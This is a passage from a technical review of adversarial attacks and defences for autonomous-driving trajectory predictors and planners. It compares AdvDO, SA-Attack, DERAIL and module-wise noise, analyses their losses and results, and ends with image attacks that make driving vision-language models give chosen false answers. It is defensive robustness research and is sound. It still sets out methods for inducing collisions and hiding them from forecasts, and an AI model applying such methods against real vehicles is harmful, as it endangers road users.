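| Attack | AgentFormer, map | AgentFormer, no map | Trajectron++, map | Trajectron++, no map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 2.20 | 1.88 | 2.10 |
| Positions, original limits | 2.34 | 2.66 | 2.53 | 2.76 |
| Positions, corrected limits | 1.88 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 2.17 |
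| AdvDO, latest state fixed | 2.23 | 2.54 | 2.48 | 2.49 |
| AdvDO, first state fixed | 3.39 | 3.81 | 3.20 | 3.58 |

With the original limits, between 9% and 14% of the altered paths turned more tightly than a car can. The corrected limits removed these violations and nearly all of the attack's effect. For AgentFormer with a map, ADE rose only from 1.83 m to 1.88 m.

AdvDO raised AgentFormer's ADE to 3.39 m without violating any physical limits, so a car that obeys those limits can still cause large prediction errors. The position attack failed to find trajectories this harmful, probably because it rescales the whole perturbation to satisfy the limits. A tester who used only that attack might wrongly conclude that AgentFormer is safe from any such car.

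Some of AdvDO's effect may come from forecasts that correctly follow a car whose motion has changed, as in the constant-velocity example. This is less likely in the version that fixes the car's latest state, because the altered path must end in the recorded state and the car can still drive the recorded future. Against AgentFormer with a map, this version raised ADE by 0.40 m, about a quarter of the 1.56 m that AdvDO added when only the starting state was fixed. The constant-velocity model's forecast would not have changed, since it depends only on the latest position and speed. The 0.40 m must therefore come from changes to the earlier history, which AgentFormer also uses. Cao and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two versions that the latest state strongly affects these models' forecasts.

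AdvDO added slightly less error when the model used a map than when it did not, 1.56 m against 1.61 m for AgentFormer and 1.32 m against 1.48 m for Trajectron++. These differences are too small to settle the disagreement between the earlier studies over whether a map makes a model more robust.

An error in the forecast for a distant car may not matter to the ego vehicle, so Cao and colleagues also weighted each error by how strongly the forecast would affect the ego vehicle's plan. For AgentFormer with a map, the weighted ADE rose by 49%, from 1.38 m to 2.05 m, while the unweighted ADE rose by 85%. Much of the added error thus fell on forecasts that would have little effect on the plan. The attack also had less effect on the forecasts for other vehicles than on the forecast for the adversarial vehicle.

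To test whether the paths look like normal driving, the researchers showed 50 of them, drawn on a map, to five licensed drivers. On average, the drivers judged that 2.2 of the 50 broke a traffic rule. The study is small, and the researchers report no comparison with unaltered paths. The question was also narrow, since a car that speeds up and slows down for no reason may attract attention without breaking a rule.

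### When the recorded future no longer fits

Because an altered past may no longer lead to the recorded future, Schumann and colleagues alter the future path too. The bicycle model continues from the end of the altered past, and the attack adjusts the future accelerations and curvatures within the same limits. A second penalty keeps this future within 0.9 m of the recorded path. The penalty depends only on the distance from the path, so the car may reach each point early or late, but it must still be able to make the recorded turn.

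Schumann and colleagues tested this on 1,024 left turns by 16 people in a driving simulator. In each turn, the driver went either in front of or behind an oncoming automated vehicle, which drove straight on at constant speed. The prediction model, Trajectron++, used 1.2 seconds of history to predict the next 1.2 seconds. Each forecast was made at the last moment when the oncoming vehicle could still have stopped before the junction. The table shows averages for attacks that maximise ADE.

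| What the attack alters | ADE | Acceleration | Largest shift of a past position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² | none |
| Positions | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² | 0.77 m |
| Positions, limits from the dataset | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² | 0.71 m |
| Control actions | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.84 m |
| Control actions, future path constrained | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.15 m |

Both attacks on positions produced paths that no car could drive. The paths' average curvature was at least 20 per metre, which is a turning radius of 5 cm or less. Zhang and colleagues' limits hardly helped, because they are derived from the dataset, and the simulator recordings include several collisions with extreme accelerations, which made the limits very loose.

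Switching to control actions removed about three quarters of the error, and constraining the future path removed most of the rest. Schumann and colleagues infer that the large errors in earlier work probably came more from physically impossible inputs than from a failure of the prediction models. This inference is convincing for their own data, where positions are 0.1 seconds apart, so a small shift implies a huge acceleration. It applies less to nuScenes, where AdvDO caused larger errors than the position attack and broke no limits.

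The remaining error is only weak evidence that Trajectron++ was wrong. With the future path constrained, ADE rose by 0.135 m while past positions moved by up to 0.15 m. Without that constraint, ADE rose by 0.92 m and past positions moved by up to 0.84 m. A car that had really shifted and changed speed would also be somewhere else a second later, so even a perfect forecast of its motion would have a similar error against the recording. Comparing the forecast with the altered future path would avoid this, but the reported ADE uses the recorded positions. By contrast, the attack on positions raised ADE by about five times the largest shift.

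### A stronger attack within the same limits

The same constraints also allow an ADE above 0.250 m. When Schumann and colleagues maximised FDE instead of ADE, ADE rose to 0.581 m. The ADE attack had moved past positions by at most 0.15 m on average, far short of the 0.9 m limit.

The penalty for straying from the recorded path probably stopped the search early. At a displacement of d metres, the penalty −ln(0.9 − d) rises at a rate of 1 / (0.9 − d) per metre. This rate is already 1.1 at zero displacement, 2 at 0.4 m and 10 at 0.8 m. The search stops roughly where the penalty grows as fast as the attack's gain, so the larger gradient of FDE lets it go further.

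The results fit this explanation. Without the penalty on the future path, the two losses produced nearly the same ADE, 1.059 m with the FDE loss and 1.030 m with the ADE loss. With the penalty, the FDE loss produced more than twice as much ADE as the ADE loss. For attacks on positions, which had no penalty on the future path, the FDE loss had no consistent advantage. It did slightly worse than the ADE loss when the penalty held each past position near its recorded counterpart (3.983 m against 4.045 m), but better when the penalty mostly limited sideways distance (4.035 m against 3.447 m).

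A tester who reports only the ADE attack would therefore make Trajectron++ look more robust than it is, and running both losses costs little.

### The same attack on other roads and models

In their work on randomized smoothing, Schumann and colleagues used this drivable attack against two neural networks, Trajectron++ and ADAPT. They kept the simulated left turns and added recordings of German roundabouts, where the adversarial vehicle tries to enter in front of the ego vehicle. The table gives the ADE before any smoothing.

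| Scene | Model | No attack | 0.25 m limit | 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turns | Trajectron++ | 0.47 m | 0.66 m | 2.06 m |
| Left turns | ADAPT | 1.17 m | 1.87 m | 2.95 m |
| Roundabouts | Trajectron++ | 0.12 m | 4.99 m | 6.34 m |
| Roundabouts | ADAPT | 0.54 m | 0.66 m | 0.75 m |

With the 0.25 m limit, the attack added less error to Trajectron++ than to ADAPT on left turns, but about 40 times as much at roundabouts, so a test on one type of road is not enough to rank the models by robustness.

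The roundabout result is also much stronger evidence of a real weakness than the left-turn result. A car that stayed within 25 cm of its recorded path moved the forecast by almost 5 m on average, possibly because a driver approaching a roundabout will either enter or wait, and a slight change in speed may switch the forecast from one to the other. The researchers do not test this explanation, but the result does show that an attack restricted to drivable paths need not be weak.

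### Hiding a collision

Schumann and colleagues also tested the false-negative collision attack, which causes a collision that the prediction model fails to forecast. When the attack altered control actions, 72% of the altered paths led to a collision, but only about 2% of the forecast paths did. Attacks on positions produced collision rates of 71% to 74%.

The largest change to any past position averaged between 5 and 7 cm, so a filter that looks for unusual driving would have little to detect. The forecast covers 1.2 seconds, which leaves the ego vehicle at most that long to react. In the recordings, the ego vehicle keeps a constant speed and never swerves.

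It is less clear that the result exposes a flaw in the prediction model. In this test, no penalty kept the future path close to the recorded one. An extra 2 m/s² of acceleration for 1.2 seconds moves a car by 1.4 m, and the attacker can also steer. A driver could leave the past exactly as recorded and turn towards the ego vehicle afterwards, and the forecast would be the same as without an attack. The study does not include an attack that changes only the future, so how much the altered past contributed is unknown. The high collision rate may mainly reflect how late a driver can decide to cause a crash. A planner could guard against that by keeping a safe distance from every path the other car could physically take, but it would have to drive more cautiously.

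The opposite attack, meant to make the model forecast a collision that will not happen, barely worked. The share of forecast paths that showed a collision rose from 1.5% to about 2%. The researchers attribute this partly to the left-turn scenario and say the attack needs further work.

All of these collision results come from one model, one manoeuvre and simulator data. In a 2026 journal version, Schumann and co-authors extend the tests to two models and several datasets, and again report significant increases in prediction errors and collision rates.

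### Making a path drivable afterwards

*SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) first uses PGD on positions to find a harmful shape, then constructs a drivable path that follows it. PGD runs from 20 random starts, with each position kept within 1 m of the original, and the best result is used. A simulated car then follows that shape by pure pursuit, which steers towards a point further along it. The point is farther ahead at higher speeds, so a faster car steers more gently, and a limit on how quickly the curvature may change keeps the path smooth. The simulated car ends at the first recorded future position, so the altered past joins the recorded future.

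On nuScenes and Apolloscape, the attack raised the ADE of Grip++ and Trajectron++ by 120% on average and their FDE by 82%. No path required an acceleration above 1.8 m/s². In contrast, about 10% of the paths from Zhang and colleagues' attack required more than 6 m/s², which Yin and colleagues take as the usual limit of an ordinary car.

SA-Attack added 3.35 m to the ADE of Trajectron++ with a map on nuScenes, compared with 1.32 m for AdvDO. This is surprising, because AdvDO optimises the drivable path itself, while SA-Attack optimises only the shape that the simulated car later tries to follow. Yin and colleagues argue that searching without physical limits avoids poor local maxima. The larger error may also come from how they construct the path. They describe building it from arcs of equal length and sampling it at equal intervals, which would give the car a nearly constant speed. If the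 recorded driver was braking, the altered past would no longer show it, and the forecast would change even if the attack had left the path's shape alone. Running the second stage on unaltered paths would show how large this effect is, but they do not report such a test.

### Training on drivable and undrivable attacks

Cao and colleagues also used AdvDO for adversarial training and compared it with training on Zhang and colleagues' position attack. They tested three versions of AgentFormer with a map.

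| Version of AgentFormer | ADE under the position attack | ADE under AdvDO | Miss rate without an attack | Miss rate under AdvDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.34 m | 3.39 m | 28.2% | 44.0% |
| Trained on the position attack | 2.72 m | 2.81 m | 37.8% | 42.2% |
| Trained on AdvDO | 2.42 m | 2.54 m | 35.1% | 36.4% |

The miss rate is the share of forecasts that the benchmark counts as wrong. Cao and colleagues report that training on AdvDO made the model 54% more robust. That matches the drop in the error AdvDO adds, as training removed 0.85 m of the original 1.56 m. Training on the position attack removed 0.58 m (37%) of that error, but the model then did worse than before against the position attack itself.

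They suggest that the unrealistic paths were the cause. This is plausible, because the model has to learn that a car which makes an impossible turn will continue as if it had not turned. Learning this is useless in real traffic and may interfere with what the model has learned about normal turns. However, the two attacks also differ in strength and search method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of realism.

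Training on AdvDO made the model more robust, so that an attack hardly changed its miss rate, but it also raised the miss rate in ordinary traffic from 28.2% to 35.1%. Since attacks would be rare, this higher miss rate would affect a vehicle on almost every journey.

A milder use of the same method improved accuracy on unperturbed data, reducing the ADE from 1.83 m to 1.69 m. The researchers moved each vehicle in a random direction (forwards, backwards, left or right) instead of searching for the worst path, and added the resulting drivable paths to the training data.

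Zhang and colleagues had worried that training a model against one attack goal would not protect it against another. In *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues tested this by training a model called LaneGCN on attacks that maximise ADE, then subjecting it to attacks meant to shift its predictions along the road. Ordinary adversarial training reduced the resulting error from 3.59 m to 2.66 m, so some protection carried over.

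The paper's own method transferred better, reducing the error from 3.78 m to 1.45 m. It adds a network that describes each vehicle's behaviour in terms a driver would recognise, including whether the vehicle is going straight, moving left or moving right, and its time gap to the vehicle ahead. The network is trained to produce the same description for the altered path as for the original, with changes in the predicted direction penalised more heavily. This makes an attack that only wobbles the path less likely to change the predicted direction from "straight" to "left".

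Across three datasets and three attack goals, the method reduced errors under attack by 26% to 73%. It also raised the clean ADE by 5% on Apolloscape, 22% on Argoverse 1 and 52% on Argoverse 2. Jiao and colleagues trained and tested on position attacks with a 1 m limit. Both Argoverse datasets record positions every 0.1 seconds, and Schumann and colleagues found such attacks impossible to drive at that spacing. AdvDO's results suggest that drivable attacks might make better training data, but the study does not test this.

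Randomized smoothing can also use drivable changes. Schumann and colleagues added random noise to the control actions of Trajectron++ at roundabouts, both in training and in use. With the 0.25 m limit, this reduced its ADE under attack from 4.99 m to 0.49 m, but raised its ADE on unaltered inputs from 0.12 m to 0.38 m. The same noise without retraining left the ADE under attack at 2.82 m, and stronger noise without retraining raised it to 10.6 m. For ADAPT, the milder noise worked best without retraining. It reduced the ADE slightly, from 0.66 m to 0.54 m under attack and from 0.54 m to 0.49 m on unaltered inputs.

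## Experiments on camera images: planners that output their own path

Changes to a camera image do not have to obey the limits of a car's motion, so PGD can limit and clip each pixel value separately, as it does for image classifiers. The output is still a trajectory, so the attacker must choose which errors to reward.

### From waypoints back to pixels

In their main experiments, Bouzidi and colleagues alter only the front camera's image. PGD starts from the unaltered image and takes 20 signed steps of 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and no value may end up more than 8 from its original. Four steps in one direction reach that limit, and the remaining steps let the search reverse changes that turn out to be unhelpful.

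The planners under attack crop the left, front and right images, join them into one strip and shrink it to 1,024 by 256 pixels. An encoder turns the strip into a bird's-eye-view map of features, which are numbers describing what lies where around the car, and a decoder turns the features into waypoints. The gradient runs back through the same stages:

∇L = Pᵀ Eᵀ Dᵀ g

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the waypoints, and D, E and P are the Jacobians of the decoder, the encoder and the crop-and-shrink step. Each pixel in the strip corresponds to about ten camera pixels, so the planner receives much less detail than the attacker can alter.

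A faint change to an image moves nothing on the road, unlike a change to a car's past positions. A plan that was safe before the attack would therefore still be safe, and a new plan that hits another car is clearly wrong.

Computing the perturbation takes 1 to 2 seconds on a consumer graphics card. That is too slow for a camera that records 12 images a second, unless the attacker reuses one perturbation for many images.

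### Planners that choose from a list

Bouzidi and colleagues attack four planners that score candidate paths and output the winner. DiffusionDrive adjusts 20 candidates to the scene in two denoising steps before scoring them. The other three planners belong to a family called GTRS. GTRS-DP scores 4,096 candidates by how closely each resembles human driving. GTRS-Aug scores 8,192 and GTRS-Dense 16,384, and both also use learned safety scores, such as the predicted risk of a collision. None of the four passes the winning path to a conventional program that checks it for collisions.

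The researchers argue that such planners are easy to attack because a dangerous candidate often scores almost as high as the safe one. If the altered features can change any score by at most s, the attacker can narrow the gap between the two candidates by at most 2s, so a switch requires 2s to exceed that gap. The researchers present this condition as sufficient, but a real perturbation may not reach the limit s, so the inequality can only rule out a switch. Evidence that planners do switch has to come from experiments.

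The attack computes its gradient through a weighted average of the candidate paths, and for the GTRS planners the weights come only from scores for how closely each path resembles human driving. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense choose a path by a combined score that includes safety, so the gradient leaves out part of what determines their choice. Using the combined score to compute the gradient might produce worse paths for these two planners.

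### The three terms of the DERAIL loss

DERAIL maximises a weighted sum of three terms, which Bouzidi and colleagues designed to produce collisions, departures from the road and uncomfortable braking. Let x_t be the forward distance of waypoint t, y_t its sideways distance, and Δ_t the distance from waypoint t to the next one. The terms are

L_forward = (1/T) Σ x_t − γ Σ |y_t|

L_boundary = (1/T) Σ |y_t| + μ max |y_t|

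L_brake = −(1/(T−1)) Σ Δ_t + λ Σ (Δ_t − Δ_{t−1})²

The first loss rewards driving far ahead without swerving, so that the car runs into whatever is in front. The second rewards moving sideways, with extra weight on the furthest point. The third rewards short steps and sudden changes in their length.

The formulas partly conflict, because the second adds the sideways movement that the first subtracts, and the third penalises the distance that the first rewards. The table shows the effect on outputs A and B from the earlier example and on two new outputs, with equal weights, γ = 1/3, μ = 1 and λ = 0.1.

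| Planned path | Waypoints | Forward | Boundary | Brake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction | (9, 0), (18, 0), (27, 0) | 18.0 | 0 | −9.0 | 9.0 |
| A: slower | (8, 0), (16, 0), (24, 0) | 16.0 | 0 | −8.0 | 8.0 |
| B: one lane to the left | (9, 1), (18, 2), (27, 4) | 15.7 | 6.3 | −9.1 | 12.9 |
| C: faster | (12, 0), (24, 0), (36, 0) | 24.0 | 0 | −12.0 | 12.0 |
| D: surges, then brakes | (9, 0), (21, 0), (28, 0) | 19.3 | 0 | −7.0 | 12.3 |

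With these constants, three very different failures get almost the same score, and a small change to any constant would change their ranking. When γ = 1/3, the average sideways movement cancels out between the first two terms, so only the furthest point counts.

Slowing down steadily, as in output A, scores worse than no attack. On a straight path with equal steps of length s, the forward term is s(T + 1)/2 and the braking term is −s, so with eight waypoints the forward term is 4.5 times as large in magnitude. Unless the attacker gives braking a much higher weight, the total rewards speed, and the third term matters mainly because it rewards jerky driving.

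The effect of these terms also depends on the shape of the road, because they measure sideways distance from the car's current heading, not from its lane. On a bend, a planned path that stays in the lane has a large |y_t|, so the forward term can take the car off the road by making it go straight.

### The denoising loss

Bouzidi and colleagues mainly compare their attack with one from robotics. In *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) attacked robot arms whose movements come from a diffusion model. Such a model starts from random numbers and turns them into a sequence of actions by repeatedly estimating the noise and removing some of it. An attacker could maximise the distance between the model's actions and good ones, but would then have to backpropagate through every denoising step.

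Their attack, DP-Attacker, needs only one step. It takes a good sequence of actions, adds known noise, and alters the image so that the model estimates this noise badly:

L = ‖ε̂(τ + ε, k, image) − ε‖²

Here τ is the good sequence, ε the added noise, k the noise level and ε̂ the model's estimate of the noise. In a targeted attack, τ is a harmful sequence, and the attacker minimises the same quantity to make the harmful actions the model's natural output.

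On a simulated task with a can, the untargeted attack reduced a robot's success rate from 92% to 2%, while random noise in the image left it at 88%. On a lifting task, the untargeted attack left the success rate at 62%, but the targeted attack reduced it to 2%.

The untargeted loss ignores the direction of the error, so a path that goes too far can have the same loss as one that stops short. Suppose the right forward distance is 10 m and the attacker adds noise of 3 m, giving 13 m. If the model estimates the noise as 1 m, removing it leaves 12 m, and if it estimates 5 m, removing it leaves 8 m. The squared error of the noise estimate is 4 m² in both cases. If a planner picks from a list, a worse noise estimate also may not change which candidate it picks. The saving in computation matters less for DiffusionDrive, which has only two denoising steps.

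### Results on four planners

The experiments use NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. A simulated car follows each plan and the benchmark scores the result. The score is zero if the car is at fault in a collision or leaves the drivable area. Otherwise, it combines progress, distance from danger, comfort and driving direction. The planner receives each scene once and cannot correct its plan.

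Besides DERAIL and the denoising loss, Bouzidi and colleagues tested PGD on the planner's ordinary training loss and on the distance between the encoder's features with and without the attack. All four attacks used the same pixel budget and number of steps. Each cell in the table below gives the drop in driving score, then the share of scenes with a collision.

| Planner | No attack | Training loss | Encoder features | Denoising loss | DERAIL |
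|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0%, 1% | 16%, 9% | 0%, 1% | 34%, 21% | 60%, 38% |
| GTRS-DP | 0%, 11% | 46%, 30% | 20%, 16% | 24%, 18% | 80%, 51% |
| GTRS-Aug | 0%, 10% | 45%, 31% | 23%, 11% | 45%, 31% | 73%, 45% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0%, 8% | 17%, 8% | 19%, 6% | 16%, 8% | 40%, 26% |

DERAIL reduced the score most on every planner. On GTRS-Dense, attacks using the training loss produced no more collisions than no attack, whereas DERAIL produced more than three times as many. The order of the other attacks varied between planners. The denoising loss beat the training loss on DiffusionDrive but did much worse on GTRS-DP, although that planner also uses denoising.

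DERAIL did not increase every kind of failure. On GTRS-Dense, the car left the drivable area in 10.5% of scenes under DERAIL and 10.7% under the training loss. The paper's conclusion gives collision rates of up to 60.4%, but in its results table that figure is GTRS-DP's rate of leaving the drivable area.

### How far the loss explains the difference

Bouzidi and colleagues state that DERAIL and the denoising attack differ only in their objective, but their appendix lists two more differences. The denoising attack starts from a random perturbation and runs the planner in training mode, while DERAIL starts from zero and runs the planner as it would run in a car.

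These differences probably mattered little. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense do not denoise, so the "denoising" attack on them is in effect the training-loss attack with a random start and the planner in training mode. The two attacks' results are within half a percentage point of each other. DERAIL reduced these planners' scores by a further 23 to 28 points, probably because of its loss.

It is harder to establish why DERAIL's loss works better. Each of its terms targets a part of the score that the benchmark reports, which gives DERAIL an advantage in this comparison. The training loss also includes errors in detecting vehicles and mapping the road, so an attack that maximises it uses some of the pixel budget on errors that don't affect the plan. An attack that maximised the waypoints' average distance from the clean prediction would separate these two explanations, because it would act on the same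 output as DERAIL without the tailored terms, but the comparison does not include one.

The researchers also removed one term at a time on a smaller set of scenes. The percentages are consistent with a set of 79 scenes. The table gives collisions first, then departures from the drivable area.

| Loss | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 63%, 41% | 66%, 82% | 61%, 29% | 49%, 5% |
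| Without forward | 41%, 38% | 53%, 53% | 44%, 33% | 18%, 14% |
| Without boundary | 47%, 4% | 59%, 32% | 59%, 15% | 43%, 4% |
| Without brake | 64%, 37% | 71%, 77% | 56%, 28% | 57%, 4% |

Removing the forward term from the loss reduced collisions on every planner, and removing the boundary term kept DiffusionDrive on the road in nearly all scenes. The attacker can therefore choose both the kind of failure and its severity through the loss, which is good evidence for the paper's main claim.

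The attack caused more collisions without the braking term than with the full loss on three of the four planners. The increases were about 0.5, 3.5 and 6.5 scenes out of 79, with fractions because the benchmark counts some collisions as half. Removing the term also lowered the overall driving score further on DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Dense, and made no difference to it on GTRS-DP. The researchers conclude that the full loss consistently does the most joint damage, but by the driving score this is true only for GTRS-Aug, by a margin of 0.01.

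An attacker could adjust the weights during the search instead of fixing them. *UniAda* (2026) presents such a scheme for driving systems that output steering and acceleration, where the attack has to disturb both at once. On three systems, the scheme increased the steering error by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than its closest competitor did.

Finally, Bouzidi and colleagues compared each attack's gradient with that of a loss that directly rewards collisions. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles. DERAIL averaged 0.35 and 0.50 on two recorded drives, and the denoising loss averaged −0.02 and −0.07. Unrelated gradients over millions of pixel values would be nearly at right angles, so DERAIL's values are far above chance. Some agreement is expected, though, because DERAIL's forward term is meant to cause collisions. The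 result explains why the denoising loss wastes much of its budget, but it doesn't show that DERAIL's particular terms are the best choice.

### Other budgets, cameras and simple defences

With a budget of 2 on the 255 scale, the attack on GTRS-Aug caused collisions in 30% of scenes. The rate rose to 51% at a budget of 8 and 54% at 16, then stayed at 54% at 32. It may have levelled off because the planner chooses from a fixed list of candidate paths, and the attack cannot make it output a path that is not on the list.

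The planners differ in how much they depend on the front camera. With GTRS-DP, attacking the front camera caused collisions in 54% of scenes, compared with 25% for the left camera and 19% for the right. With DiffusionDrive, the rates were 44% for the front camera and 41% for each side camera, so protecting only the front camera would achieve little.

Bouzidi and colleagues also computed a single perturbation in advance and added it to every image. On DiffusionDrive it caused collisions in 35% of scenes, compared with 44% for perturbations computed separately for each image. On GTRS-DP it reduced the driving score by 76%, slightly more than the 74% for individual perturbations. This should not happen if PGD finds the worst case, because the shared perturbation is also allowed for each image. Either 20 steps were too few, or a higher DERAIL loss does not always mean a lower driving score.

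Three simple defences (changing the colours, blurring the image and adding noise) helped one planner, DiffusionDrive. Blurring reduced its collision rate from 44% to 27%. On the GTRS planners, no defence changed the rate by more than 4 percentage points, and some raised it. The attacker did not account for any of these defences, so DiffusionDrive's improvement might shrink against an attacker who did.

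### A patch on the car ahead

In the patch experiments, the attacker can alter only a rectangle on the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 metres ahead. The patch is half the vehicle's width and half its height in the image, so it covers about a quarter of its area. Across all test drives, the patch had a much weaker effect than pixel changes.

| Planner | Collisions, no patch | Random patch | DERAIL patch |
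|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

DiffusionDrive's tenfold rise is still a serious weakness, while the patch barely affected GTRS-DP, the planner with the most collisions under pixel changes. Bouzidi and colleagues fitted a separate patch to each recorded drive and tested it on scenes from that drive. A patch would probably do worse on a street it was not fitted to.

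The paper also reports success rates, but these are misleading because an attack counts as successful if the driving score falls at all. By this measure, patches of random colours succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases and DERAIL patches in 51% to 69%. On one drive, a random patch had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug without causing any additional collisions. The pixel attack's 100% success rate on all four planners means only that the score fell in every case, so the collision rates are a better guide to the danger.

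### Noise between a planner's modules

Some planners consist of several neural networks, called modules, that researchers train together. UniAD, for example, has modules that track other road users, map the road, forecast motion, predict which areas will be occupied and plan the path. In *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) alter both the camera images and the features that pass between these modules.

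The attack adds noise at five points: the images, the features of tracked objects, the map features, the forecasts, and the features describing the ego vehicle's intentions. It runs the whole planner, adds up the losses of all five modules, subtracts a penalty for large noise, and updates all the noise together with signed gradient steps. The experiments used nuScenes.

| Attack on UniAD | Average planning error | Collision rate |
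|---|---|---|
| None | 1.09 m | 0.32% |
| One perturbation for all images | 1.31 m | 0.45% |
| A separate perturbation for each image | 2.90 m | 2.27% |
| Images and features between modules | 5.37 m | 4.33% |

The last attack can add noise in more places than the others, so its stronger results are unsurprising. It also requires an attacker who can write to the planner's memory while it runs, and such an attacker could presumably just replace the finished path. The attack is useful for finding where errors spread from one module to the next.

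*RobustE2E* (2024) uses the same idea in a benchmark of attacks on UniAD and a simpler planner, ST-P3. In one experiment, the researchers added noise at a single point and compared the loss of a nearby module with that of the planning module. The nearby module's loss did more damage to the intermediate tasks, increasing the motion forecasts' error by an average of 2.32 m, compared with 0.19 m for the planning loss. The planning loss did more damage to the final plan. This agrees with DERAIL's results on very different planners, where attacking what the planner perceives was also much less effective than attacking the path directly.

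*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) provides a weaker hint in the same direction. Images that PGD had altered to hide road boundaries from a map-building model moved the path of another planner, VAD, by only 0.46 m on average. But the gradients came from a model other than VAD, which may largely explain why the effect was small.

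The benchmark also ranks PGD with an L2 limit as the least effective of its six attacks. An L2 limit restricts the overall length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, instead of each value separately. *RobustE2E* gives one limit, 0.2, for every attack. If that number applies directly to the L2 length, the ranking would reflect the attacks' unequal budgets rather than their methods. Spread over the 4.3 million values of one nuScenes image, an L2 length of 0.2 allows a typical change of about 0.0001 per value, some 2,000 times less than the box limit allows.

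A later study by some of the same researchers scales the limits to the size of the image, using an L2 limit of 240 to match a box limit of 0.2 (0.2 × √1,440,000 pixels = 240). With these limits, the L2 attack was still weaker than the box attack on UniAD, where it caused a planning error of 1.62 m against 2.43 m. It was stronger on VAD, with 1.24 m against 0.93 m, so neither limit is more dangerous in general.

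### Training a planner against module-wise noise

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence called MA2T. It continues training an already trained planner while PGD adds noise to the input of every module. The noise maximises the sum of all the modules' losses, and the training minimises that sum.

MA2T also adjusts the weight of each module's loss every 100 training batches. A module whose loss is falling more slowly than the others' gets a higher weight. The researchers report that this lowered the planning error by 0.08 m. However, the weights they report for UniAD all stayed within about 2.5% of equal, so it is surprising that they made a measurable difference.

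The table compares MA2T with ordinary adversarial training, which adds noise only to the images. AutoAttack is a combination of several strong attacks.

| Planner and attack | No defence | Ordinary adversarial training | MA2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, none | 1.08 m | 1.46 m | 1.28 m |
| UniAD, PGD | 2.43 m | 2.00 m | 1.72 m |
| UniAD, AutoAttack | 2.55 m | 2.31 m | 1.78 m |
| VAD, none | 0.73 m | 1.26 m | 1.08 m |
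| VAD, PGD | 0.93 m | 1.31 m | 0.89 m |
| VAD, AutoAttack | 1.35 m | 1.42 m | 1.24 m |

On UniAD, MA2T removed about half of the error that PGD added, but it increased the error without an attack by 0.20 m. The tradeoff looks poor on VAD, where the defended planner's error without an attack (1.08 m) is higher than the undefended planner's error under PGD.

The VAD figures also raise doubts about the attack. Under PGD, the defended planner's error was 0.89 m, lower than its 1.08 m without an attack, although PGD is meant to increase the error. On the undefended VAD, PGD was also slightly weaker than a single FGSM step, which produced an error of 0.96 m. Either the search failed on this planner or the measurements are not comparable, and in both cases the 0.89 m is not evidence of robustness.

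In a stricter test, the attacker can add noise to every module. Without the defence, UniAD's error was 2.59 m when the attack used the sum of all module losses and 5.97 m when it used the planning loss alone, again because the planning loss targets the path directly. MA2T reduced the 5.97 m error to 2.48 m, still about twice the defended planner's error without an attack.

The researchers also tested both planners in CARLA, a driving simulator, adding the same precomputed perturbation to every image. The attack lowered VAD's driving score from 37.7 to 25.6, or to 35.4 when VAD was trained with MA2T. UniAD's score fell only from 39.4 to 37.9, so the defence had little room to improve it. The reported results do not include the defended planners' scores without an attack, so they do not show whether the defence worsens normal driving in the simulator. Training UniAD with MA2T took three passes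 through the data, each lasting a day on eight data-centre graphics processors.

### Planners that write their path as text

Some newer planners are vision-language models, which take images and a written question as input and reply in text. They may write their waypoints one token (a word, number or part of one) at a time. Developers usually train such models with cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers use. *Less is More* (2025) argues that this loss suits words but not coordinates, because it ignores how close two positions are.

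The same property affects an attack. Suppose a planner writes a waypoint's sideways position as a single token from 0 to 4 metres, and the right answer is 0. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy could produce either of these outputs:

| | Chance of "0" | Chance of "1" | Chance of "4" | Cross-entropy | Expected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output P | 10% | 90% | 0% | 2.3 | 0.9 m |
| Output Q | 10% | 0% | 90% | 2.3 | 3.6 m |

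The loss is the same for P and Q, although P keeps the car near its lane and Q puts it in the next one. Targeted attacks have a similar limitation. If the target is "4", an output that gives "3" nearly all the probability has the same loss as one that gives "0" nearly all of it, provided that "4" is equally likely in both.

An attacker with access to the probabilities could use the expected position instead, the same kind of weighted average that DERAIL uses for lists of candidates. The loss is then a distance in metres again, but the average is harder to compute when a number spans several tokens, because each token's probabilities depend on the tokens before it. *Less is More* avoids this problem in training by using special tokens as placeholders for waypoints and treating each waypoint as a point in continuous space with some uncertainty. An attacker could use the distance losses for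 ordinary trajectories against this kind of planner.

Attacks on driving vision-language models have mostly aimed at sentences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, maximise the probability of a chosen false answer:

L = Σ log p(false answer | altered images, question)

The sum runs over several images and several wordings of the same question, so that the attack does not depend on one phrasing. In tests on recorded scenes, the attack reduced the overall score of the DriveLM model by 17% and that of the Dolphins model by 10%. These scores combine measures of language with grades from a chatbot, and cannot be converted into a path error in metres.

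When the attacker lacks the model's probabilities, or wants one loss for models with different output formats, the meaning of the text can serve instead. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) converts the model's answer and a target sentence into lists of numbers called embeddings, and minimises

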